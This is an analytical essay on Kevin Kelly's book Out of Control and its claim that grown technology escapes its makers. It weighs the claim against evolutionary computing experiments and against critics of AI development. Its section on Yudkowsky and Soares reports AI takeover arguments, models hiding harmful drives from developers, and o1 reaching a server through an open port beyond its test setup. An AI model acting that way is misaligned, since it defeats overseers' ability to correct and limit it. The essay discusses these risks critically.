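# Kevin Kelly's Out of Control and the claim that technology grown like life escapes its makers

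## What the book says and the terms it uses

*Out of Control* (Addison-Wesley, 1994) is a long work of popular science and speculation by Kevin Kelly, an American magazine editor. Kelly argues that people can no longer plan the most complicated machines and institutions in advance and will have to grow them, which means setting up a process such as evolution and accepting parts that nobody specified. Such systems adapt and repair themselves somewhat as organisms do, but their makers have less control over them than a clockmaker has over a clock. Kelly calls this exchange "a great bargain". In the summary on his website, he puts the loss more mildly, saying that people must build guidelines and self-governance into such machines and give up "some of our total control".

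Kelly came to the subject as an editor, not a scientist. According to Margins' *Kevin Kelly*, a short author page, he ran Whole Earth Review, a journal of unorthodox technical news, from 1984 to 1990, and was the first executive editor of the technology magazine Wired from 1993. He worked on the book during both jobs, and in *Still Out of Control*, an essay of 2026, he dates the start of the writing to 1989. He was reporting on several young or revived fields: cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines; artificial life, the attempt to get lifelike behaviour out of software and robots; and the study of complex systems, which looks for rules common to things as different as ant colonies and markets. Rheingold's admiring review, also titled *Out of Control*, adds chaos theory and theoretical biology to the list. Kelly told The Independent that the book once had the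 subtitle *The Rise of Artificial Evolution*. Artificial evolution means producing programs, molecules or designs by repeated copying, variation and selection instead of by planning them. He now regrets only the book's title. He wrote in 2026 that it has "a negative vibe" and that he had meant a new kind of partial control more than a loss of it.

### The born and the made

Kelly opens the argument in an airtight glass module at Biosphere 2, a closed-ecosystem project in Arizona. Plants, soil and microbes recycle his air, water and waste while fans and pipes circulate them, and neither the living things nor the machinery could keep him alive alone. He sees the module as a small version of what is happening everywhere, as "the born" (all of nature) and "the made" (everything people construct) "are becoming one".

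In *Out of Control*, Kelly concedes that machines and living things seem to overlap partly because people have stretched the meanings of "mechanical" and "life". He also sees two trends. Human-made things are behaving in more lifelike ways. By the early 1990s engineers had got self-replication, self-governance, limited self-repair, mild evolution and partial learning to work in machines. Life is also becoming more engineered, a trend far older than genetic engineering. Generations of gatherers turned the root of a wild weed into the garden carrot, so Kelly counts the carrot, like the milk cow, as a human invention. Both are his models for future products, which he says will be "grown rather than manufactured".

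Kelly also makes the stronger claim that clockwork logic can build only simple contraptions, and that only the logic of living things can assemble a thinking device or any large, workable system. His list of traits borrowed from life is evidence that some of life's methods work in machines, but it doesn't show that every other method would fail.

In *Out of Control*, Kelly uses "vivisystem" for any system, born or made, that behaves in a lifelike way. A meadow, a robot, a corporation and an economy all count. He treats the word as interchangeable with several others, including "swarm system". But "vivisystem" describes how a thing behaves, while "swarm system" describes how it is organised. Whether that organisation reliably produces lifelike behaviour is a factual question, and treating the terms as synonyms can obscure it.

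A swarm system has four features in his account:

- No central authority imposes control.
- The parts are autonomous. Each reacts to its own internal rules and to conditions in its own neighbourhood, and takes no orders from a centre.
- The parts have dense connections to one another, though not to a hub.
- Causes run between peers, in loops. One part affects its neighbours, whose responses come back and affect it in turn, so that small causes can have large effects and the reverse.

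Kelly admits that nobody had yet examined systematically how much each of these contributes.

Kelly contrasts swarm systems with the opposite extreme, a clock or factory assembly line, in which one operation follows another in a fixed order. He calls such predictable, step-by-step machinery "clockware" and adaptable machinery built as a swarm system "swarmware". The two extremes exist only in theory, and every real system is a mixture, with a factory nearer the clock and a telephone network nearer the swarm.

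The last basic term is emergence, the appearance in a whole of properties that its individual parts lack. Kelly takes the term from biologists such as William Morton Wheeler, an ant specialist who thought a colony was a kind of organism and insisted that "emergence" was a technical description with nothing mystical in it. Kelly's most everyday example in *Out of Control* is the whirlpool in an emptying sink. Its shape persists while water streams through it, and nobody would expect it from studying a single water molecule. A whirlpool requires many molecules, just as an avalanche requires many grains of sand. Temperature is also emergent, since one molecule alone in space doesn't really have a temperature.

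Kelly also uses an example from computer animation that was built on purpose. The computer scientist Craig Reynolds wrote a few rules for each animal in a simulated group, roughly that it should avoid bumping into its neighbours, keep up with the others and not stray too far. The rules didn't describe a flock, yet the animals flocked, and the film *Batman Returns* used the method for its bats and penguins. By adjusting the strength of each rule, Reynolds could make the group move like sparrows or like fish, though he couldn't control where any one animal went.

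### Two pictures of a hive mind

A hive mind is the coordinated behaviour of a swarm system that no single member directs or holds. Kelly, who kept bees, starts with a real hive. When a colony outgrows its home, a large part of it leaves with the queen and settles in a cluster while a few scouts look for a new site, such as a hollow tree or a gap in a wall. Each scout returns and dances on the cluster, more vigorously for a better site. Other bees watch, inspect the sites with the most vigorous dances, and join the dance for the one they visited if they find it good. This draws more visitors, and support for the leading site grows until one dance crowds out the rest and the swarm leaves for that site.

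The queen follows the swarm and has none of the supervisory duties that Xenophon attributed to her in antiquity. Few bees other than the scouts see more than one candidate site, so the comparison between sites is spread across the swarm, in the rates at which rival dances gain and lose followers. This is the book's clearest example of Kelly's four features, and the colony's survival depends on making the right choice.

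Kelly's other example is a crowd of people. *Out of Control* describes a computer-graphics conference in Las Vegas in 1991, where just under 5,000 people each held a cardboard wand, red on one side and green on the other. The graphics programmer Loren Carpenter had set up a camera that picked out every wand and software that counted the colours. He put the video game Pong on a giant screen and gave each half of the hall one paddle. More red moved the paddle up and more green moved it down, with its movement set by the average. The crowd played reasonably well from the start. When Carpenter sped up the ball without warning, the players adjusted within a second or two. He then asked the audience to form a green "5" on a map of the seats, and people near the edges of the figure flipped their wands back and forth until the numeral was sharp.

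Then he loaded a flight simulator. The left half of the hall controlled roll, the right half pitch, and the crowd tried to land.

The crowd could not land the simulated plane. In Pong the paddle responds immediately, but a plane takes a while to bank after the controls move. When people saw the plane tilting, they flipped their wands. Nothing seemed to happen, so more people flipped theirs. By the time the plane responded, the combined correction was far too large, and the crowd then overcorrected the other way with the same delay. The plane swung about and came in wing first. The crowd pulled up, circled, made a second bad approach and pulled up again. As the plane climbed, it began to roll. The crowd kept it rolling, and 5,000 novices completed a full roll and gave themselves a standing ovation.

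Kelly concludes that averages work badly at "the decisive moments of touchdown". Collective control works when many small corrections can add up and everyone sees the result at once, and it fails when the result comes late and the task allows little error at one instant. That seems right as far as it goes, but the evidence is one evening's show, and Kelly describes no attempt by a lone beginner at the same controls. Delay makes single pilots overcorrect too, so the lag may be more to blame than the crowd. The audience is also a less pure swarm than the hive, because Carpenter chose the tasks, wrote the averaging rule and projected a picture of the whole for everyone to see. Kelly himself points out that no bird in a flock ever has such a picture.

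### What swarm systems give and what they cost

Kelly lists five benefits of swarm systems. They are adaptable because, unlike a clockwork device, a swarm can adjust to events its builder didn't foresee, and the whole persists while parts die or change. They are evolvable because the place where adaptation happens can move over time, so a change that begins in a single body may end up in the genes or spread through a population. They are resilient because so many parts work in parallel that small failures have little effect. They are boundless, by which he means that growth can feed on itself and produce more order, unlike the feedback in a loudspeaker system, which produces only a screech. They also generate novelty, because small causes can have big effects, individual oddities survive, and the number of possible combinations is enormous (a hundred parts with two states each have more than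 10 to the power of 30 joint arrangements).

Kelly also lists five drawbacks under the heading "apparent disadvantages". Two concern efficiency and speed. Swarm systems are nonoptimal because they duplicate effort, as a frog does when it lays thousands of eggs for a couple of surviving young. They are also nonimmediate. A simple machine works as soon as someone switches it on, but a complex swarm needs time for each of its layers to settle. The other three drawbacks concern control.

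"Noncontrollable" is the strongest word on the list, and Kelly backs it with a slogan: "Wherever the word 'emergent' appears, there disappears human control." But his explanation describes only a loss of direct command. Nobody can command a swarm system part by part, but someone can still guide it indirectly by applying pressure at a few points of leverage, as a shepherd gets a flock into a pen by using a dog to exploit the sheep's fear of wolves. Emergence by itself doesn't rule out control, since temperature is also emergent and people can set it with a thermostat.

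Kelly uses "nonpredictable" to mean that a swarm system's complexity affects its course in ways nobody foresees. He writes that emergent novelty is fun in a video game but would be a national emergency in an air traffic control system.

Kelly calls a system "nonunderstandable" when its causes run in so many loops that nobody can trace an event back to what set it off. If A causes B and B causes A, and thousands of other parts are also involved, the cause of any outcome is spread across the whole network. Kelly thinks people can live with that, because they grow, eat and improve tomatoes without knowing exactly how a tomato cell works. He adds that people remain responsible for a system whether they understand it or not, "so understanding would sure help". He lists being hard to understand alongside being hard to predict, but a gardener who can't explain the tomato cell can still predict the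 fruit quite well, so a system may be dependable in use even if its inner workings are opaque.

Based on this list, he advises using clockware where a job demands supreme control and swarmware where it demands supreme adaptability, and he expects most jobs to need a hybrid. He thinks people gladly accept worms and local outages on the Internet of the early 1990s, which had 17 million computers by his count, in exchange for a network that never goes down as a whole. He is more cautious about autonomous robots than his title suggests, and bets that people will give up some of the robots' adaptability to keep them from going off on their own.

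The book mentions neural networks only briefly. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that each combine the numbers they receive and pass on a result. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections step by step to improve the network's score on a chosen measure, and nobody sets them by hand. Kelly wrote in 2026 that such networks, which underlie today's chatbots, are "the prime example" of the bottom-up, emergent systems he had described, and that a new edition would give them several chapters.

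### Reception

Kelly (2008) writes in *Out of Control, The Illustrated Edition* that the book ran to 230,000 words and was years overdue. By his own account, it drew little attention in the United States. In *A Blurb From the Past*, he blames its size, his obscurity as a first-time author and the frantic months after Wired's launch, during which he mislaid a letter from Arthur C. Clarke calling the book "an amazing achievement". Toohey (2026), in *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994*, also says it was "mostly ignored in the US".

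That verdict is somewhat too broad, because business and technology editors noticed the book even if the general press largely didn't. The list of reviews on Kelly's website includes Fortune, Harvard Business Review and Electronic News, all within months of publication, and Technology Review a year later, where the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was sceptical of the science. Kirkus Reviews, which serves the book trade, praised the "fascinating characters and oddball insights". In Britain, Rocco's *Formication in the new world* (1994) was enthusiastic. By 2008 the book was selling better than when it first came out.

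China Daily (2010) described how the new Chinese translation was made. One translator started in May 2008 and had covered only a quarter of the text by the end of the year. The project's organiser, Zhao Jiamin, then recruited eight more online, and the nine of them finished in a month and a half, settling terminology among themselves. Zhao called this a perfect example of Kelly's principles at work, but it is a better example of the hybrid, because he revised the whole manuscript himself at the end to give it a single style.

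Kelly thinks the timing was lucky because Chinese entrepreneurs were then building large systems from scratch. He calls the edition a best-seller but gives no figure. According to Wang's *The China Tech Canon*, Zhang Xiaolong, the creator of the messaging app WeChat, made the book required reading at the technology company Tencent. Product managers on the WeChat team carried copies around, and Zhang said that any product manager who hadn't read it had an incomplete knowledge structure.

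## Kelly's case that growing a system means giving up control

Kelly makes the case for giving up control mostly in two late chapters of *Out of Control*, one on artificial evolution and one on the future of control. He scatters it over interviews and anecdotes, but it comes down to this:

- Engineers can plan a machine only up to some degree of complexity. Past that point they can't foresee how the parts will interact, and they can't test every case.
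- Evolution has no such ceiling, because nobody has to understand the thing that is improving. It takes only variation and a test that favours some variants over others.
- The products are therefore often obscure, and the only sure way to find out what they will do is to run them.
- So people who want machines of this kind must accept less control in exchange for more power.

Kelly relies on large software to argue that there is a limit to how complex a system people can engineer. Telephone companies ran programs with millions of lines, and a few bad lines had knocked out service across whole regions. This is good evidence that big programs are hard to test, but weaker evidence for a limit, because operating systems have since grown to tens of millions of lines. People planned and wrote most of those lines, and the systems work well enough with constant repairs.

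Kelly relies mainly on Danny Hillis to support his case for the power of evolution. Hillis designed the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 simple processors working at once. He told Kelly that engineering and evolution are the only known ways to make very complicated things, and that evolution will make the more complicated ones, a view he could cite an experiment to support.

### Hillis's sorting networks

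Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to evolve a sorting network that could sort any 16 numbers in as few steps as possible. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. In 1962 Bose and Nelson needed 65 steps and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others got down to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Green reached 60 later in 1969, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

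Hillis filled the computer with 65,536 candidate networks, each stored as strings of numbers that served as chromosomes and listed the positions to compare. In every generation, the computer tested each candidate on a sample of lists and scored it by the share it sorted correctly. It dropped the worse half and bred the rest by splicing together strings from candidates near each other on a grid, adding about one random mutation per thousand sites. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 steps, no better than Bose and Nelson's.

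Two problems held these runs back. Populations settled on a fairly good design that any small change made worse, so they stopped improving. The tests also became too easy to distinguish better candidates from worse ones, because after a few generations nearly every candidate passed nearly every test.

Hillis's remedy was to let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite", as he called them, was a group of 10 to 20 test lists that shared a grid location with a sorting network and scored a point for every list the network failed to sort. When many networks had the same flaw, the parasites that exposed it multiplied, and the flawed design lost its advantage. The tests stayed hard, and each network needed only a few of them per generation, which saved computing time. The earlier runs had tended to stall after a few hundred generations, but these showed no sign of stalling after tens of thousands.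 The best network they produced had 61 steps, one more than Green's and fewer than any of the other human designs.

People had supplied about half of the winning design before the evolution began. Most of the best known networks for 16 numbers begin with the same 32 comparisons, and Hillis put those 32 into the whole starting population and randomised only the rest. The process was therefore not quite as blind as Kelly suggests when he presents it as evolution coming within a step of the best human work. Hillis also set the minimum length at 60 so that a run could match Green's record, which meant that no run could beat it.

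Sorting networks are also unusually easy to check. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort anything, and for 16 inputs there are only 65,536 of these sequences, so a computer can try them all. Hillis told Kelly that he would sooner fly in a plane whose software had evolved among thousands of such adversaries than in one whose software he had written himself. But 65,536 cases can't cover everything that can happen to a plane, and evolved tests can explore only the situations the simulator allows for.

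### Ray, Sims and Brooks

The biologist Tom Ray let programs evolve without setting a target. He wrote an 80-byte program that could only copy itself, and let it multiply, with occasional errors, inside a simulated computer called Tierra. Shorter programs still multiplied faster, because they took less time to copy and each program got about the same share of processor time. *Evolving Parallel Computation*, a later paper on the system, reports that much smaller "parasites" appeared, which ran the copying instructions of neighbouring programs, and that the programs that could still copy themselves unaided eventually got down to 22 bytes.

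Ray had planned neither result, and they are the book's best example of evolution producing an unplanned way of life. They fit less well with the claim that evolution leads to greater complexity, because the individual programs got simpler. Only the population became more complex, with parasites now living off hosts.

Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, used human taste to select pictures. His software showed a set of pictures, each computed from its own equation. A viewer picked the most interesting ones, and the software altered and combined the equations behind them to make the next set. One of the resulting equations produced a picture that Sims could not explain, even though he could see the whole equation.

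Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built his robots in layers rather than evolving them, and got each layer working before he added another. The bottom layer might stop the robot from bumping into things, the next might make it wander, and the one above that might make it explore. The upper layers could override the lower ones, which Brooks left unchanged, and no central program held a map of the world. *Out of Control by Kevin Kelly* (2022), a blogger's selection of passages, includes Brooks's standard for an artificial being. It should do useful work and survive for weeks or months in a real environment without human help.

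Brooks also coined the phrase "fast, cheap and out of control", for small robots that would explore other planets. By "out of control" he meant only that no one on Earth would steer them. He decided what every layer should do, so his robots were grown only in the loose sense that they were built up bit by bit. If anything, they count against Kelly's claim about the ceiling, because an engineer who adds one tested layer at a time may get much further than one who tries to design the whole machine at the start.

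### Unwanted side effects

Kelly asked Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complex systems research, how someone evolving a product can select out unwanted side effects. Kauffman answered, "You can't."

Selection keeps whatever scores best on a test, along with all its other traits, whether or not the test measures them. A breeder who keeps only the hens that lay the most eggs also keeps whatever else those hens have in common, such as brittle bones, and finds out about it later.

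Taken literally, though, Kauffman's answer is too strong. Once the breeder knows about the bones, she can select for strong ones as well, though she will probably get fewer eggs. Hillis's parasites automated the search for faults. Kauffman is right about the faults that nobody has noticed or knows how to measure, and a new kind of machine may have many of them.

*Out of Control* makes the same point in a fable set in what was then the near future. In the winter of 2001, three young graphic artists at Disney turn Mickey Mouse into a software character who can walk, leap, dance and show surprise on his own. The animators later give him the ability to learn, so that he repeats gestures that worked in earlier takes and responds to Donald Duck and Goofy. After five years he is a very good comic actor with a bad temper. He is hostile to Donald and balks at walking off a cliff on cue, because he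 has learned to avoid edges. His programmers can't remove these faults without disturbing the skills he learned along with them, so the directors put up with him as they would with any difficult star.

The cliff is the best detail in the story because there the fault and the skill are the same habit. But Kelly simply stipulates that Mickey's traits are too tangled for anyone to change one of them alone. We would have to examine the inside of real learning systems to find out whether they are like that. Also, since Mickey is software rather than a human actor, the studio could restore a copy saved before the temper developed and lose only what he had learned since.

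### How much control Kelly thinks people lose

Kelly says that "out of control" is an exaggeration. He treats control as a matter of degree, from a machine that does exactly what its operator commands to something that nobody can influence. Nearly everything he cares about lies between these extremes, with the shepherd and his dog in the middle.

He also proposes "co-control", his word for authority shared between a maker and a creation that acts partly by itself. His example is the Airbus A320, an airliner that entered service in 1988. The pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces within limits. In normal flight, the computers prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the plane stalls.

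The A320 is a good example of shared authority, but a poor guide to sharing authority with something grown, because its software is clockware. Engineers wrote down its limits and tested them before the plane carried passengers. The software also restrains the pilot, whereas most people worry about whether humans can restrain machines. The example doesn't show whether a person could restrain a machine whose limits nobody wrote.

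Kelly's advice to keep clockware for jobs where control is vital, and his bet on tamer robots, fit a more moderate thesis: making a system more adaptable usually means giving up some control, and people can decide how much to give up. This is more believable than the claim in the book's title, but it doesn't always hold. Hillis's parasites, for example, made the sorting networks both better and more thoroughly tested.

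### Not designed, not understood, not predictable, not steerable

Kelly often moves straight from "nobody designed this" to "nobody controls this." But there are four separate claims here, and any one can be true of a system without the others: that nobody designed it in detail, that nobody understands how it works, that nobody can predict what it will do, and that nobody can steer it.

Kelly's own favourite examples, the milk cow and the carrot, count against his claim that growing a system means giving up control. Nobody designed either, and the people who bred them knew nothing about genes, yet farmers control both without much trouble. A farmer has a fair idea of how much milk a cow will give and how she will behave at a gate. Farmers steer cattle from day to day with fences and feed, and over generations by choosing which animals breed.

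People can sometimes understand a system that nobody designed. No one planned Ray's parasites, but researchers later worked out that they were using their neighbours' instructions. People can also predict what a system will do without understanding it. Nobody understands Sims's equation, but it gives the same picture every time the computer works it out. Similarly, anyone can check the behaviour of Hillis's sorting network in full without knowing why its steps come in the order they do. Even when people can't predict a system, they can still have some control over it. Viewers of Sims's pictures couldn't know what the next set would look like, but their choices could push the series towards spirals or clouds.

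Kelly's argument that growing a system means giving up control is stronger for systems that keep changing after they go into use. A seed company can test a carrot variety before selling it, and next year's carrots will be much the same. Mickey went on learning, so a test of the young Mickey was a poor guide to how the old Mickey would behave.

Part of Kelly's argument is nearly a logical truth, since anyone who uses evolution to get a design that nobody has thought of cannot know beforehand what the design will be. But the maker can examine the result afterwards, throw it away, or use it only where it can do little harm. Ray took a precaution of this sort when he ran his programs on a simulated computer. They were written in its own instruction set, so a stray copy could not have run by itself on an ordinary machine. It also helped that the programs were tiny. Cattle are much less clever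 than the people who keep them, which limits how far anyone should carry the comparison.

### Kelly's later statements

Kelly has kept to the middle position since. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he wrote that people can no more demand obedience from technology than from life, and that they should sometimes surrender to its lead and sometimes try to bend its course. In *Still Out of Control* (June 2026), he called this position "para-control" and said he found nothing to retract or correct in *Out of Control* except the title and some typos. He conceded that a completely decentralised system may not get people all the way to what they want, but thought that starting from the bottom up was usually best.

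In the same essay, Kelly lists problems that nobody has solved since 1994, and the list weakens his argument more than he seems to think. People still don't know how to build a system that keeps raising its own complexity, or how to program an evolutionary system so that its way of evolving also evolves, and they have no working measure of complexity. Around 1990 he would have guessed that at least one of these problems would be solved by now. The claim that evolution goes on where engineering stops depends on systems that keep getting more complex, but in the book's experiments the sorting networks levelled off at 61 steps and the self-copying programs at 22 bytes. Kelly makes one exception, for neural networks, which he says have worked much better than anyone predicted.

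John Smart (2026), president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, takes the idea much further than Kelly. He proposes a "95/5 Rule", which holds that about 95% of any healthy complex system is locally controlled and unpredictable in the long run, while only about 5% is predictable and directed from the top. He credits Kelly's book with describing the 95%. He bases the ratio on "my own research" but gives no data or method. He also doesn't say whether the percentages refer to parts, decisions, energy or something else, so nobody could test the rule on a new case. The word "healthy" also makes it easy to dismiss exceptions as unhealthy systems.

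According to figures Smart takes from the research organisation Epoch AI, computing for small, locally run AI is growing twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the big central platforms, and local AI should overtake central AI in capability by 2031. These growth rates don't support a fixed ratio, because if they held, local computing's share would pass 95% and keep rising. A central laboratory may also have built the model that runs on someone's own laptop. And since Smart himself calls the top 5% "critical", that small share of control could still matter more than the rest.

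He is more persuasive when he compares AI to domestic animals. He argues that people keep the systems that serve them well and retire the ones that serve them badly, much as breeders do. The comparison resembles Kelly's example of the cow, and it works as long as people can tell which systems are serving them badly.

Kelly and Smart disagree about whether AI can already make itself smarter. Kelly wrote in June that nobody had yet made an AI that could, though it seemed close. Smart thinks this happened in February, when OpenAI announced that a version of its GPT-5.3-Codex model had helped debug its own training.

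Kelly does expect people to be less directly involved in most of what AI does. In a talk in China on 22 September 2026, reported in Sina's *凯文·凯利：未来五年，99%的AI可能不会直接面对人类* (2026), he predicted that within five years 99% of AI might never deal directly with a human being. Most of it would consist of agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone, and these would call on other agents, trade with them and negotiate. If he is right, people will control very few of these agents directly, as a pilot controls a plane, and will guide the rest from several steps away.

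None of this alarms Kelly. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) introduced an interview with him in the week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the interview, Kelly complained that people expect AI either to bring heaven on earth or to kill us all, with nothing in between, "which seems kind of silly to me". He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects things to improve slowly and unevenly, with new problems at every step.

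He also told Gilman that a singularity, a change so large that it reorganises everything, is visible only in retrospect. Language was one, and nobody at the time could have announced it. That is a fair reason to distrust both people who put a date on the next one and people who are sure that none is near. A possible middle course between paradise and extinction doesn't make either outcome unlikely.

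## Critics who fear the loss of control and critics who doubt the theory

Some of Kelly's critics accept most of what he says about grown systems but think he is wrong to be cheerful about it. One of them, Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom), says in *Out of Control* itself that he does not want nanotechnology to evolve.

Nanotechnologists hoped to build machines that could copy themselves, since one tiny machine is useless and nobody could assemble trillions by hand. But if the copies vary and pass on their variations, selection will favour the machines that copy themselves fastest, whether or not they still do their job. Ray's programs evolved into parasites this way, but they did no harm inside a simulated computer. Merkle's design ruled out such evolution because his machines would carry no full set of instructions and would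 depend on a signal broadcast from outside. A machine that lost the signal would stop.

Kelly can easily accommodate Merkle's design, because he recommends clockware wherever control is vital. But the design shows that engineers can take self-copying from life without taking evolution too, whereas Kelly tends to treat the lifelike traits as coming together.

### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI companies are already growing something nobody should grow. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. A chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is called "Grown, Not Crafted". *Resources for Chapter 2*, a page on the book's website, warns that AIs "violate many assumptions" people make about human inventions.

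According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), AI researchers first tried to discover the principles of intelligence, much as aeronautical engineers worked out which shapes make good wings. When progress stalled, they turned to training neural networks. After billions of rounds of automatic adjustment, a network gives intelligent answers, but nobody has learned what intelligence is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process to giving a plant soil, water and sunlight. Biologists can link some genes to traits, but engineers know even less about a network's connection strengths.

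Kauffman's point about unwanted side effects also applies to motives, because training shapes a system's motives only indirectly, by rewarding what it does. Natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food, and so gave them a taste for sugar. Once people could make whatever they liked, they made sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, a company that rewards a model for pleasing people may give it a drive that merely happened to please people during training. A much more powerful model might satisfy that drive by drugging people so that they express happiness.

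Yudkowsky and Soares think training is very unlikely to give an AI drives that would be good for people in all circumstances, because very few of the possible drives would be. They also expect capable systems to be persistent. In a hacking test, the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, so OpenAI's model o1 got in through an open port and started the server itself. A superhuman AI wouldn't need to hate anyone to do harm, they argue, just as people destroy orangutans' forests for the land. They say it would win any conflict as surely as the chess program Stockfish beats a human, even though nobody can name the winning moves beforehand. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes their conclusion that if anyone builds such a system with anything like current methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

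The weakest step is from "training may not produce the drives its designers want" to "it will almost certainly produce fatal ones". Selection also favoured love for one's children, and most people who like sucralose still have it. A company can also test a model and retrain it, whereas nobody supervised evolution and corrected the taste for sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this works only while the model is too weak to resist or to hide its drives. That is a serious answer, but it makes the outcome depend on how early developers can find a bad drive, which we can't determine from the sugar analogy.

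Other readers have complained about the book's reliance on such stories. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found that it did not fully explain some of its premises. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that it offers "vague theoretical arguments" and long parables where they expected evidence. They are not neutral, since critics accuse their own AI work of endangering the world. But they are right that a parable can show how a disaster might happen without showing that it is likely.

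### Whether people had to grow it

Kelly believes that people have no other way to make a machine this complicated, a view Yudkowsky has long rejected. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls a man who admired neural networks because they solved problems without anyone knowing how. He replied, "If you don't know how your AI works, that is not good." He argued that ignorance is a fact about the person, so it can't be what makes the network succeed. Chemistry was once mysterious too, and alchemists memorised recipes. After chemists understood what was going on, the work became easier and people could tell which projects were hopeless.

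Yudkowsky listed several plans for building AI without understanding intelligence. One was to evolve it, on the grounds that natural selection is the only method known to have worked, an argument close to what Hillis told Kelly. Yudkowsky granted that this would succeed in the end, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon. He objected that the builders couldn't predict that the result would be any good.

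Yudkowsky and Soares still think that people can understand intelligence. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on their book's website, they recall vitalism, the once common belief that chemistry and physics could never explain life. Scientists who declare things beyond understanding have usually been wrong. Kelly is not a vitalist, but he moves too quickly from observing that nobody has found a plan to concluding that nobody could.

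Part of Yudkowsky's essay has held up poorly since 2008. Another plan on his list was to run the best neural networks on a supercomputer as fast as the brain. He did not include it among the plans that would eventually work, yet it is the closest to what AI companies later did without a theory of intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson had warned him at the time that some systems may be just "a mass of details" with no short principle to find. Kelly would agree. But the success of neural networks doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point about safety, because a machine can work very well before anyone knows whether it is safe. He also told Hanson that whether a compact theory exists and whether people will find it in time are separate questions. That is why he and Soares want AI companies to stop before they build superhuman systems.

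### Whether people can shape it

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which trains the Claude models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he agrees that training is "more akin to 'growing' something than 'building' it" and says the results are unpredictable and hard to control. But he rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable.

Amodei mainly disputes a slightly different argument from the one about sugar. Some pessimists think that a model trained on many kinds of task will learn that power helps with all of them, and then seek power everywhere. Amodei replies that this assumes a model with one narrow goal, which is not what his researchers find. In his account, a model picks up many humanlike characters from human writing, and later training mostly selects among them. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of drives drawn almost at random from a huge range of possibilities is misleading,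 because training starts from something close to us. This is only partly reassuring, since human writing also contains tyrants and murderous robots. Amodei accepts a milder version of the worry, that some odd behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and that powerful models could do enormous damage with them.

Throughout the later stages of training, Anthropic tries to shape Claude with a "constitution", a document describing the values and character it wants the model to have. It also uses interpretability, research that tries to work out what a network's internal parts do. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that still ticks and finding the part that will soon fail. The comparison is odd for something grown, since a watchmaker knows what each part is for. Amodei said a feasible goal for 2026 was to get Claude to "almost never" go against the spirit of its constitution. That was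 a target set by the head of the company that sells Claude, and with millions of users, "almost never" could still mean many failures.

Amodei is closer to Kelly than Yudkowsky is. Both think people can guide a grown system without specifying its parts, as a shepherd guides a flock. They differ over what people can safely leave unexplained. Kelly compares a system that nobody understands to a tomato, which people can grow without knowing how its cells work. Amodei thinks a hidden fault in a powerful model could cause a catastrophe that nobody has the chance to correct.

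In Wired, Kelly (2017) argued that the fear of an AI takeover rests on five assumptions with no evidence behind them, including that AI is already getting smarter exponentially and that intelligence can grow without limit. He also denied that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could simply pass us. He is right about the scale, but that doesn't answer the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that an AI no cleverer than a moderately gifted human genius could beat us if it could copy itself at will and work much faster. The assumption about rapid progress also looks far better supported than it did in 2017. Amodei writes that models went from struggling with elementary arithmetic to making progress on unsolved mathematical problems in about three years, and models have since solved some famous ones.

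### Mystery in place of mechanism

Thirteen years before Yudkowsky complained about mysterious AI, Mitchell (1995) made a similar complaint about *Out of Control*. She worked in one of Kelly's favourite fields, and reviewed the book for Technology Review while directing a programme on adaptive computation at the Santa Fe Institute. She expected methods inspired by biology to be the future of computing and enjoyed Kelly's reporting, but she objected to his philosophy.

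Kelly writes that "the Net" conveys "a power beyond understanding". Mitchell restates the passage in plainer English, saying that networks have many connected parts, that information can spread across them, and that their behaviour is usually hard to analyse mathematically. Her version keeps nearly all of the content and drops the awe. She also objects, rightly, to Kelly's talk of a "swarm logic" and a "nonlinear" causality that differ from the ordinary kinds. When bees choose a nest site, each dance and visit is ordinary cause and effect, and the whole is hard to follow only because there are so many steps and loops.

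Mitchell also worried about the word "evolution", because she thought its air of mystery attracted Kelly as much as what the programs could do. Early AI researchers had promised thinking machines within ten years, and when the machines didn't arrive, some people decided that AI didn't work at all. She feared that an "almost religious faith" in evolution would lead to the same kind of disappointment. Her view on this has held up better than Kelly's, since the great success has come from neural networks, which their makers mostly train by adjusting the numbers in one network rather than by breeding a population of competing ones.

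Kelly could fairly reply that his book contains plenty of mechanisms, including the bees' dances and Hillis's parasites. Mitchell also overstates the Las Vegas audience's success when she writes that it "succeeded in controlling" the flight simulator, since it never managed to land. But the episode supports her general case. An engineer can act on the explanation that a crowd overcorrects when the controls respond late, but not on the inspiring claim that a crowd can fly a plane.

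The two also disagree about the book's last chapter, which offers nine principles called the "Nine Laws of God". Mitchell thought they were nice observations but too vague to explain much. In 2026 Kelly wrote that the nine "really do work", and cited Wikipedia's success as an example of how far a bottom-up system can go. Few people predicted that success, but examples of success don't help anyone predict when such a system will fail.

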